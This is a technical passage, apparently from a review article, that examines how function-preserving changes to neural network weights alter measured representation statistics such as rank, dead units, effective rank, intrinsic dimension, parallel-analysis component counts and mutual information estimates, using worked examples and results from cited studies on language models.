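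*SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves the new, copied weights exact but trains them differently from the old ones. It resets the optimiser's stored averages for the new weights only, and temporarily raises the learning rate more for the new weights than for the old. With the full method, doubling the width midway through training reduced total training compute by up to 35% compared with training the wide model from the start.

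### Flipping ReLU neurons

In a ReLU network, rank can change for a given set of inputs even when the network has no spare neurons. Martinelli and colleagues point out a symmetry that comes from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z.$$

Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore changes its activity by a linear function of the input. If several neurons flip together, their linear changes can cancel. Consider three neurons with weighted sums $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1-x_2$, all with outgoing weight 1. The three sums add up to zero, so flipping all three neurons leaves the output unchanged for every input:

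| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Original neurons | Flipped neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,3)$ | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 |
| $(2,1)$ | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $(1,-3)$ | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always positive in the data, as pixel brightness is, and vary independently, the original layer has rank 2 and one dead unit, while the flipped layer has rank 1 and two dead units. GELU and SiLU, which are common in transformers, satisfy the same identity, so neurons that use them can flip in the same way.

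This example also contradicts the result of Petzka and colleagues mentioned earlier, at least as Zhao and colleagues summarise it. The three neurons each switch on at a different boundary, yet neither scaling nor reordering turns the original layer into the flipped one.

In general, the flip works if the weighted sums, multiplied by their outgoing weights, cancel for every output. This is unlikely by chance when there are many outputs. A wider network can supply the missing linear function with an extra pair of neurons. Their weighted sums are $z$ and $-z$, and their outgoing weights are opposite.

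In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) bring these constructions together for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that all the symmetries they list affect hidden activity through three operations and their reverses: adding a neuron's activity, duplicating it, or multiplying it by a nonzero number. Duplicating and scaling don't change the rank, so only adding or removing activity can. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, and it excludes changes that involve several layers.

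### Directions missing from the data

The changes described so far preserve the output for every input. A larger class of changes, which Zhao and colleagues call data-dependent symmetries, preserves it only on a particular dataset.

Suppose the two hidden neurons compute $a$ and $b$, the readout is $(2,1)$, and $b$ equals $a$ throughout the data. If the second neuron computed $a$ instead, the activations and outputs on this data would not change, and the rank would still be 1. On a new input with $a=1$ and $b=0$, however, the original network would output 2 and the changed network would output 3. On new data where $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the rank would be 2 in the original network and 1 in the changed one. Changing how a layer responds to input directions absent from the data therefore has no effect on its statistics until those directions occur. Braun and colleagues' equations for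 two-layer linear networks include a free term for these directions.

The rank can also change on the data itself. Because the second neuron always equals the first on this data, its outgoing weight can move to the first neuron, giving the readout $(3,0)$. The second neuron then has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely. If they are set so that it carries a third, independent input $c$, the rank rises to 2 while every output on the data stays the same. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a general procedure that disconnects every neuron whose activity on the data is a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

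If two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same data points, one can replace each with a positive combination of both without changing the network's outputs on that data, as long as the mixing is invertible. The ReLU acts linearly on the pair for these data points, so the next layer's weights can undo the mixing. The rank stays the same, but the correlations between these neurons and the rest of the layer can change.

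These networks may behave differently on inputs outside the data, and training can favour some over others. A penalty on squared weights pushes the weights that read an unused direction of activity towards zero, because they add to the penalty without affecting the training outputs. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, the trained network will then not respond to activity in that direction if a later input produces it.

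A real layer can have a direction with exactly zero activity, such as a dead ReLU unit, so the claim that real layers never have one is too strong. But most unused directions in a trained layer carry a little activity, so disconnecting neurons usually changes the outputs slightly.

### How far the rank can move

The next layer forms $u = W_2h + b_2$, whose covariance matrix is $W_2CW_2^{\top}$. Multiplication cannot raise the rank, so the hidden layer must have at least the rank of $u$. For a linear layer of $D$ neurons, the same argument applied to its own weights gives an upper limit. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's input, then $C = W_1\Sigma_xW_1^{\top}$, and therefore

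$$\operatorname{rank}(W_2CW_2^{\top}) \;\le\; \operatorname{rank}(C) \;\le\; \min\bigl(D,\ \operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_x)\bigr).$$

Every rank between these limits is possible. Suppose a linear layer of 100 neurons feeds ten output scores that vary in ten independent directions, and its input has rank 50. Ten neurons are enough to produce the scores. If the other 90 output zero, the layer has rank 10. They can instead carry up to 40 more input directions, with outgoing weights of zero, which gives any rank up to 50. Choi and colleagues observe that the rank in the upper layers of classifiers is typically close to the number of classes, near the lower limit.

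The output of a ReLU layer can have a higher rank than its input. For example, a single input $a$ that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 has rank 1, but the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ together have rank 2. With more values of $a$ and more neurons that switch on at different thresholds, the rank can reach the width of the layer or one less than the number of values, whichever is smaller.

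The lower limit on rank also depends on the activation function. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in a tanh network with one hidden layer, their symmetries always keep every neuron of the smallest equivalent network, up to scaling, so the rank cannot fall below that network's. In a ReLU network, each essential switching boundary needs at least one neuron, but that neuron can be active on either side of the boundary. This is why flipping could lower the rank from 2 to 1.

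These lower limits assume that the next layer's weighted sums stay the same. If several later layers can change too, the limits may nearly disappear. Choi and colleagues argue that, in principle, a single neuron could encode everything relevant to the answer, for example by taking a different value for each class, and later layers could decode it. Ordinary training might never produce such a network.

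### Dead units and sparsity

Each dead unit gives the covariance matrix a row and a column of zeros. If $P_d$ is the share of dead units in a layer of $D$ neurons, Choi and colleagues express this as

$$D\,P_d \le D - r, \qquad P_d \le P_s.$$

The second inequality holds because every dead unit also counts towards the sparsity $P_s$. A layer of 100 neurons with rank 10 can have at most 90 dead units, but it may have none, because the ten directions can involve all 100 neurons.

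An invertible map can bring a linear layer to this maximum, such as one that subtracts the mean and rotates each neuron onto an eigenvector of $C$. This leaves $D-r$ neurons with no variance. For example, rotating two copies of $a$ by 45° gives $\sqrt2\,a$ and $0$. The rank is 1 before and after the rotation, but only the rotated layer has a dead unit. Choi and colleagues report that, in their experience, training never produced such perfect alignment, even with penalties meant to encourage sparsity.

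Shifts also affect dead units. If a linear layer adds 1 to every neuron and the next layer's bias cancels the shift, a dead unit becomes a constant neuron. It no longer meets the definition of dead, but it still carries no information about the input, and the rank hasn't changed.

Scaling each neuron by a positive number preserves both dead units and sparsity, because zero activations stay zero and nonzero activations stay nonzero. Rotation mixes neurons, and a mixture of zero and nonzero values is usually nonzero. In the digit classifiers described earlier, 13% of fifth-layer units were dead, both originally and after random positive scaling. None were dead after applying the matrix of near-equal mixtures, and 2% were dead after whitening. The last two maps don't preserve the function of a ReLU network, so they show only how much the share of dead units depends on the choice of neurons.

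Changing the width of a ReLU layer can still change its sparsity. In the small example layer, 7 of the 12 entries are zero. Adding three dead units raises the sparsity from 58% to 79%, while instead adding three always-active neurons with no outgoing weights lowers it to 29%. Neither addition changes the network's output.

Choi and colleagues trained networks with penalties that increased sparsity or, separately, lowered a rank estimate. Neither penalty helped, even when the data had only ten independent factors, and strong penalties often reduced accuracy. The experiments used artificial ten-class data with 10 to 500 independent factors, and handwritten digits reduced to 10 to 500 directions. They tested the reasoning of people who recommend sparse activity because they believe a few independent factors generate most data.

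## Numerical estimates of rank and dimension

Exact rank is unchanged by any invertible map, but researchers rarely report it for a trained layer because slight noise raises it almost to the maximum that the numbers of neurons and inputs allow. They usually report estimates of rank instead, and changing the weights can alter these estimates without changing the output or the exact rank.

### Why exact rank is rarely reported

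Two neurons with identical activations have an activation matrix of rank 1. If rounding changes one neuron's activation by a ten-millionth on some inputs, the rank becomes 2. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* that even slight random noise almost always gives a matrix full rank, whatever its original rank. Choi and colleagues had the same problem with tiny eigenvalues and reported stable rank instead.

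One remedy, used by Feng and colleagues, is to count only the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. For a layer's activity with the means subtracted, the singular values are proportional to the standard deviations along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Small noise no longer affects the count, but scaling a neuron still can. Suppose a ReLU neuron varies a thousandth as much as the others, so a 1% threshold leaves it out. Scaling the neuron up by a factor of 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 brings it into the count without changing the output.

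Feng and colleagues also ranked the directions of an image classifier's final hidden layer by variance and counted how many of the top directions it needs to keep 95% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 131 out of 2,048. This count is more closely linked to the network's behaviour than one based on variance alone, but it still depends on the scale of each neuron, because scaling changes the order in which the directions are counted.

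### Definitions and a worked example

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $C$, and let $p_k = \lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be each direction's share of the total variance. The table applies the common estimates to three versions of the network that outputs $2a+b$. Their hidden neurons compute $(a, a+b)$, $(a, b)$ and $(10a, b)$, and their readouts are $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0.2,1)$. The covariance matrices are

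$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Estimate | Formula | $(a, a+b)$ | $(a, b)$ | $(10a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the covariance matrix | $\sum_k\lambda_k^2/\lambda_1^2$ | 1.02 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank of the data matrix | $\sum_k\lambda_k/\lambda_1$ | 1.15 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$ | 1.29 | 2 | 1.02 |
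| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k)$ | 1.46 | 2 | 1.06 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | The same, with $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ in place of $\lambda_k$ | 1.80 | 2 | 1.36 |
| Components for 90% of variance | Smallest $k$ with $p_1+\dots+p_k \ge 0.9$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact rank | Number of nonzero $\lambda_k$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The data matrix here is the representation with each neuron's mean subtracted. The first five estimates equal the exact rank when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, and fall towards 1 as one direction comes to dominate. Small eigenvalues add almost nothing to the stable rank of the covariance matrix, and of the five estimates they add the most to the effective rank from singular values.

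*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives the participation ratio as $\operatorname{Tr}(C)^2/\operatorname{Tr}(C^2)$, where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a covariance matrix, $\operatorname{Tr}(C^2)$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The ratio is $3^2/(1+1+1+4) = 9/7 \approx 1.29$ for the first network and $101^2/10{,}001 \approx 1.02$ for the third.

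Ipsen and Saibaba prove in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) that the covariance version of stable rank never exceeds the data version. The two are easy to confuse, and Choi and colleagues use the same name for both. They compute the values they report from the covariance matrix, but apply their penalty to the activity of each batch without subtracting the mean.

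### Which changes the estimates survive

A rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Multiplying all activity by the same number $c$ multiplies every eigenvalue by $c^2$, and this factor cancels in all the formulas. So neither rotation nor uniform scaling changes any estimate in the table.

Per-neuron scaling, however, can change these estimates. The second and third networks differ only in the scale of one neuron, but their participation ratios are 2 and 1.02. General invertible maps can produce almost any value. For any matrix of rank $r \ge 2$, Ipsen and Saibaba construct one invertible matrix that raises its stable rank to $r$ and another that brings it as close to 1 as desired. If the layer is linear, the next layer's weights can undo either map.

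A ReLU layer restricts the range, because scaling cannot remove correlation. For two neurons with correlation $\rho$, scaling can give any participation ratio above 1, up to a maximum of

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho^2},$$

which occurs when the variances are equal. If $\rho = 0.71$, the maximum is 1.33. Theiss and colleagues prove a more general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer: function-preserving changes can give each neuron's contribution to the similarity matrix any positive weight. The similarity matrix is the table of inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix would have, up to a constant factor, if one did not subtract the means, so the estimates change with those weights.

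Copying a neuron as described earlier also changes the estimates. Neurons that compute $(a, a, b)$ have eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0 and a participation ratio of 1.8, compared with 2 for $(a, b)$. Deleting one of the copies therefore raises the estimate, although deleting a neuron can never raise the exact rank.

For ReLU and gated layers, one can compute the estimate from the correlation matrix instead, since per-neuron scaling does not change correlations. Rotation does change this version of the estimate, so the covariance version is better for the residual stream, where RMSNorm allows rotations that leave the network's outputs unchanged.

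### One name, several numbers

Even for fixed weights, the value of "effective rank" can vary widely depending on how it is computed. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) computes it from covariance eigenvalues. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) averages singular values over examples and three training runs, then computes the effective rank of the average. Averaging the effective ranks instead can give a different result. For two examples with singular values $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the average of the effective ranks is 1.5, but the effective rank of the averaged singular values is 1.75.

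*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured the difference in Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 1,024 components in its residual stream. In the middle layer, a single direction held 99.5% of the variance because a few activations were extremely large. The table includes RankMe, a version of effective rank computed from the singular values of the activations without first subtracting their mean.

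| Middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B | Effective rank from eigenvalues | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vectors | 1.06 | 120.13 |
| After dividing each token's vector by its root-mean-square size | 308.96 | 718.24 |

All four numbers describe the same unmodified model. Rotation doesn't change a vector's size, so the estimates in the second row, which divide each vector by its size, are as invariant under rotation as those in the first.

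Component counts are just as sensitive to large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in layers with very large activations, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose activations grow gradually, to at most 30 or 40 in Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components.

Some ways of handling outliers make an estimate lose its invariance to rotation. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) checks its estimates by clipping the five neurons with the highest variance at three standard deviations from their means. The outliers it measured were moderate, with the highest-variance neuron accounting for about 9% of the variance on average. Clipping acts on individual neurons, so a rotation changes which values are clipped, and the clipped estimate is no longer invariant. Discarding whole vectors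 of unusual length avoids this problem because rotation preserves their lengths.

### The dimension of a curved surface

A layer's activity can also lie on a curve or curved surface whose dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is lower than the rank of the activity's covariance matrix. If two neurons output $\cos t$ and $\sin t$, their activity traces a circle as $t$ varies. The circle has dimension 1, but the covariance matrix has rank 2. Ipsen and Saibaba instead use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue.

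One definition of dimension uses the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point. If this number scales as $r^d$ as $r$ shrinks to zero, the dimension there is $d$. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot raise this dimension. If the map has an inverse that also meets this condition, the dimension stays the same. Every invertible affine map meets both conditions, and so does any smooth map with a smooth inverse, at least over a bounded region.

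Researchers estimate this dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. With $T_i$ for the distance from a point to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, a common estimate is

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

The popular TwoNN method estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, these two distances tend to be almost equal, so the ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is high.

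Rotation and uniform scaling preserve the distance ratios, but scaling neurons separately can change both the ratios and which points are neighbours. For example, if two neurons carry independent inputs $a$ and $b$, their activity fills a two-dimensional region. Dividing the second neuron's activity by a million and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the distances then depend almost entirely on $a$, so the dimension estimate is close to 1, although the true dimension is still 2.

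Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that the estimates don't follow even the general pattern of the true dimension across layers. Almost every kind of layer limits how much it stretches distances, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates commonly rise through the early layers, as they did in image classifiers and, on 10,000 text prompts, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

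The true dimension isn't a useful target for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so token sequences of finite length can produce only separate points, and a set of separate points has dimension zero. The points may still lie near a surface when viewed at a coarser scale, but the result then depends on the chosen scale, so researchers should report both.

Schulte and Rügamer found that the neighbour-based estimates rose and fell across layers in much the same way as the eigenvalue entropy used to calculate effective rank. They suggest that both reflect how evenly variance spreads over directions. The resemblance is some evidence that the spread of variance drives the estimates, but not proof.

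### Parallel analysis and the choice of axes

Counting components requires a cut-off, which parallel analysis can derive from the data. It keeps the components whose eigenvalues are larger than unrelated neurons would produce. The column-permutation version shuffles each neuron's values separately across the inputs, which preserves those values but removes the neuron's relation to the others. The threshold for each ordered eigenvalue is, say, the 95th percentile of its values over many shuffles. The count starts at the largest eigenvalue and stops before the first one that does not exceed its threshold.

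Karasan (2026) shows in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that this count depends on the axes. Shuffling leaves each neuron's variance unchanged and makes its covariances with other neurons zero on average, so the average shuffled covariance matrix keeps only the diagonal of the original. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of the original matrix but changes its diagonal, and so changes the thresholds.

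The network with neurons $10a$ and $b$ shows the effect. Its eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Every shuffle keeps the variance of 100 on the diagonal, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is always at least 100. The original eigenvalue of 100 does not exceed it, and parallel analysis keeps no components. Now rotate the neurons by 45°:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}50.5&-49.5\\-49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

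The eigenvalues are still 100 and 1, but with many inputs the first threshold falls to just above 50.5, and parallel analysis keeps one component.

Karasan tested whether this matters in practice with a method for detecting whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method takes the passage's token vectors at three depths of a language model, selects directions by parallel analysis, and scores how much of the answer's token vectors lies along those directions. It classifies the passage as containing the evidence if the score is above a threshold.

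Karasan tested five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets, which covered financial filings, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Each pair of model and dataset had 50 test questions, each with one passage that contained the evidence and one that didn't. Karasan applied five rotations to each model's residual stream and checked on sample prompts that the models still generated the same tokens. Four models use RMSNorm, but Pythia-1B uses LayerNorm, so its rotations kept the all-ones direction fixed.

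Across the 75 comparisons, the component count changed for a median of 79% of the passages and the decision for a median of 26%. The changes in count were small, with a median of 2 from a starting median of 39. Even small changes in the score are evidently enough to move some passages across the fixed decision threshold.

In one control, repeating the shuffles with a new random seed and no rotation changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the 1,200 decisions, so chance variation in the shuffles cannot explain the result. In another, Karasan only subtracted the means, so that rotation left the observed eigenvalues the same up to rounding. Rotation still changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts, and these changes must come from the thresholds.

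The full method also divides each neuron by its standard deviation. Every variance is then 1 on any axes, which removes the main effect in the worked example. But this scaling does not commute with rotation, so rotation can change the observed eigenvalues too. The experiment does not separate this effect from the finer differences between shuffles on different axes.

A better shuffle cannot solve the problem. Karasan proves that no procedure using only the observed activity can meet three requirements: keep each neuron's set of values exactly, rotate its reference data whenever the original data rotate, and change the covariances. Since a rotation can turn any direction into a neuron's axis, the first two requirements force the procedure to keep the set of values along every direction. Those values determine the full set of activity points, so the procedure can only reassign the points to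 different inputs, which leaves the covariances unchanged. Random Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction would meet the rotation requirement, but they do not keep each neuron's values.

Scores that don't change under rotation worked about as well. One keeps the leading directions that explain 90% of the variance, and another, ridge shrinkage, gives every direction a weight that increases smoothly with its variance. The table gives the median AUROC, which is the probability that a passage with the evidence scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance).

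| Score | Median AUROC | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 0.703 | Changes the score |
| Directions with 90% of variance | 0.697 | None beyond rounding |
| Ridge shrinkage | 0.712 | None beyond rounding |
| Probability the model gives the answer | 0.689 | None beyond rounding |

The invariant scores therefore lose nothing noticeable, though none of the internal scores consistently beats the model's own answer probability. The study covers only small models and one task, and the controls use one new seed and one rotation. The impossibility theorem requires all rotations, so it doesn't cover LayerNorm models, which allow only some rotations. For these models, Karasan gives a separate example in which the count changes from 0 to 1.

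The results show that the function a model computes doesn't determine the count from parallel analysis. They don't rule out using the method on one particular model, because its decisions were stable on one fixed set of weights and rotations don't happen by accident.

### What claims about language models need

A rank estimate can describe a model's function only if it is unaffected by changes to the measured layer that leave the network's outputs the same. Estimates from the residual stream of an RMSNorm model meet this condition if they depend only on eigenvalues. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that, in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of attention outputs is about 60% of the width, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Attention and feed-forward outputs rotate with the residual stream they are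 added to, so this comparison doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

Activity inside a gated feed-forward block fails the test. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of these blocks. Effective rank grew almost in proportion to width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07, but the participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60. They conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, and that wide blocks leave much of their capacity unused.

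The pattern may well be a real regularity of training, but low variance alone does not show that capacity is unused. In these blocks, scaling a neuron's up weights and inversely scaling its down weights changes both estimates without changing any prediction. To test whether the pattern depends on scale, one could repeat the measurement after rescaling each neuron so that its up and down weights have equal norms. Deleting the low-variance directions would test whether the model uses them.

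A claim that high rank is healthy, or low rank harmful, also needs evidence that the estimate rises and falls with performance. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples. The prediction loss on unseen text was 75% higher than after normal training, yet the effective rank nearly doubled, from 174.8 to 329.2. A learning rate that was too high also harmed the model. RankMe fell in all three of those runs when the mean was subtracted, but rose in two of them when it was not.

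Li and colleagues, who used RankMe to study the training phases described earlier, likewise found that fine-tuning could raise its estimate of rank while performance on unfamiliar data got worse. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models and found that the effective rank of the final readout matrix helped predict performance but did not determine it. Adding the same vector to every row of that matrix would change its effective rank without changing any predicted probability, because all the scores at a given position would shift by the same amount.

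Estimates of dimension also depend on the number of inputs and the width. For $D$ independent neurons with equal variance and a bell-shaped distribution, the participation ratio measured on $N$ inputs is about $DN/(D+N)$. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, it is about 500, half the true value. Dividing an estimate by the width can reverse a trend. *When Less is More* (2026) studied models that compress long texts into a few vectors. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the effective rank rose from 857 to 1,169 but fell from 85% to 23% of the width.

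Claims about intrinsic dimension are the hardest to support. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that TwoNN estimates peak in the middle layers of several language models, and confirms this on five separate samples of 10,000 text sequences. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. The pattern is repeatable, but agreement between models doesn't establish that their activity lies on surfaces of about 20 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer show that these estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows, so surfaces with quite different dimensions could give similar estimates. To support the claim, the same method would have to recover known dimensions from artificial data with the same width and number of points.

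## Mutual information and its estimates

Like exact rank, the mutual information between a layer and its input is unchanged by invertible affine maps of the layer's activity, but it is also unchanged by invertible nonlinear maps. In a network without noise, its exact value is usually infinite or a constant set by the number of examples. Researchers therefore publish estimates, most of which depend on the scale of the activity.

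### Why relabelling keeps the information

The formula for $I(x;h)$ is a sum that uses the probability of each pair of input $x$ and activation vector $h$, but not the numbers inside $h$. If an invertible function $\psi$ replaces every $h$ with $\psi(h)$, each pair keeps its probability, so the terms of the sum stay the same.

A second proof also covers continuous activity. It uses the data processing inequality, which states that no processing of $h$ can increase the information it carries about $x$. Applying it first to $\psi$ and then to its inverse gives

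$$I(x;\psi(h)) \;\le\; I(x;h) = I\bigl(x;\psi^{-1}(\psi(h))\bigr) \;\le\; I(x;\psi(h)),$$

so the two values are equal. The same argument works for the correct answer $y$. The function only has to be invertible and measurable, a technical condition that any function one could compute satisfies. For example, replacing the earlier circle of activity $(\cos t, \sin t)$ with the angle $t$ lowers the rank from 2 to 1 but keeps the information. The next layer's weights could not undo this map, so it is a relabelling and not a function-preserving change.

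Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the invariance as an advantage because it let them describe a whole layer by two numbers, $I(x;h)$ and $I(h;y)$. These numbers are the same for two equivalent layers, even when their individual neurons encode entirely different features.

### Activity that the next layer ignores

A network's function still does not determine the information in its hidden layers, for the same reason that it does not determine their rank. The earlier network outputs $2a$, which does not depend on $b$. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent, that each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that the correct answer is $b$.

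| Hidden neurons | Readout | Information about the input | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $0$ | $(2,0)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $a$ and $a$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $a$ and $b$ | $(2,0)$ | 2 bits | 1 bit |

All three networks give the same useless output, but the third network's hidden layer fully determines the answer. Copying a neuron changes neither value, while adding a neuron that the next layer ignores can raise both. The output depends on $x$ only through $h$, so $I(x;h)$ is at least the information that the output carries about the input. It is at most the input's entropy, $H(x)$, the total uncertainty about the input in bits.

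Flipping ReLU neurons can also change the mutual information, even if the layer has no unused neurons. In the earlier example with three neurons, the inputs $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$ originally produce $(1,3,0)$ and $(3,1,0)$. After the flip, both produce $(0,0,4)$, so the layer no longer distinguishes them.

### Infinite and constant values

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, describe a drawback of the invariance. They prove that if the input is continuous and the activation function is tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU, the mutual information $I(x;h)$ is infinite for almost every choice of weights. Each further binary digit of a neuron's output typically gives about one more bit of information about the input, and an exact real number has infinitely many digits. An ordinary ReLU can make the value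 finite, because it turns whole ranges of inputs into zero. The information about a class label is always finite, since it cannot exceed the label's entropy.

On a finite data set, the mutual information between the input $x$ and the activations $h$ is finite but nearly useless. If $N$ equally likely examples all produce different activation vectors, then $I(x;h) = \log_2 N$ whatever the network has learned, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. The value changes only when two examples start or stop sharing a vector. It therefore stays constant as the weights change, except for sudden jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it.

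Because of this invariance, mutual information also doesn't measure how easily a later layer could use the activity. Suppose four inputs are equally likely, with the first two in class 0 and the last two in class 1. One neuron outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 on them, and another outputs 0, 2, 1 and 3. Both carry 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the class, but a single threshold separates the classes only for the first neuron. Amjad and Geiger construct similar pairs, and also pairs that differ in how well they tolerate noisy inputs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already noted that randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one. They proposed adding a little noise to fix this.

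### Binning and added noise

To get a finite value that varies during training, researchers replace the activity with a coarser version. One common method, binning, divides each neuron's range into intervals and treats two activation vectors as equal if each neuron's values in both vectors fall in the same interval. The other computes the information as if random noise had been added to $h$.

A single Gaussian signal shows why the noise method depends on scale. Let $x$ have variance 1, let the neuron output $sx$, and let the noise $z$ be Gaussian with variance 1. The noisy value $sx+z$ has variance $s^2+1$. A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$, and the information is the entropy of the noisy value minus that of the noise:

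$$I(x;\,sx+z) = \tfrac12\log_2(s^2+1) - \tfrac12\log_2 1 = \tfrac12\log_2(1+s^2).$$

| Scale $s$ | Outgoing weight | Output without noise | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | $x$ | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 1 | $x$ | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 | $x$ | 3.33 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 | $x$ | 6.64 bits |

All four networks compute the same function, and the exact mutual information is infinite in each. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) uses the same family of networks to show that networks with identical outputs can have very different mutual information estimates, though its printed formula omits the factor ½.

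For a whole layer of Gaussian activity, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every neuron, the estimate depends only on the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix:

$$I = \tfrac12\sum_k \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With unit noise and Gaussian $a$ and $b$, the mutual information for the three versions of the network that outputs $2a+b$ is 1.16 bits with neurons $(a,a+b)$, 1 bit with $(a,b)$ and 3.83 bits with $(10a,b)$. Rotating the layer changes none of these values.

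Real activity isn't Gaussian, so researchers often use bounds. Saxe and colleagues give an upper bound that treats the $N$ examples as the only possible inputs:

$$I \le -\frac1N\sum_i\log_2\left[\frac1N\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

The upper bound depends only on the distances between activation vectors relative to the noise. If all the vectors are different, shrinking the activity moves the bound towards 0 and enlarging it moves the bound towards $\log_2 N$, so scaling alone can produce any value in between. The matching lower bound replaces $\sigma^2$ with $4\sigma^2$, which is the same as halving all the activity in the upper bound, so it depends on scale in the same way.

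Binned estimates depend on the choice of axes as well as on scale. Suppose two neurons take the values $(\pm2,\pm1)$, with all four combinations equally likely, and each neuron has one bin for negative and one for positive values. The four vectors fall in four different cells, so the estimate is 2 bits. After a 45° rotation they fall in only two cells, and the estimate drops to 1 bit.

### Noise that belongs to the network

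The analyst adds noise only when calculating the estimate, so the next layer never receives it. As Saxe and colleagues explain, estimated information can therefore rise from one layer to the next, although exact information cannot.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained networks whose hidden neurons add Gaussian noise to their values and pass on the noisy values. The noise makes the information finite and a property of the network. It also changes which rescalings preserve the function. If a neuron outputs $sx+z$ and its outgoing weight is $1/s$, the network's output is $x+z/s$. The output noise has variance 1 when $s=1$ and 0.01 when $s=10$, so the difference between 0.5 and 3.33 bits now reflects a real difference in behaviour. Rescaling the noise together with the signal would preserve both the output and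 the information.

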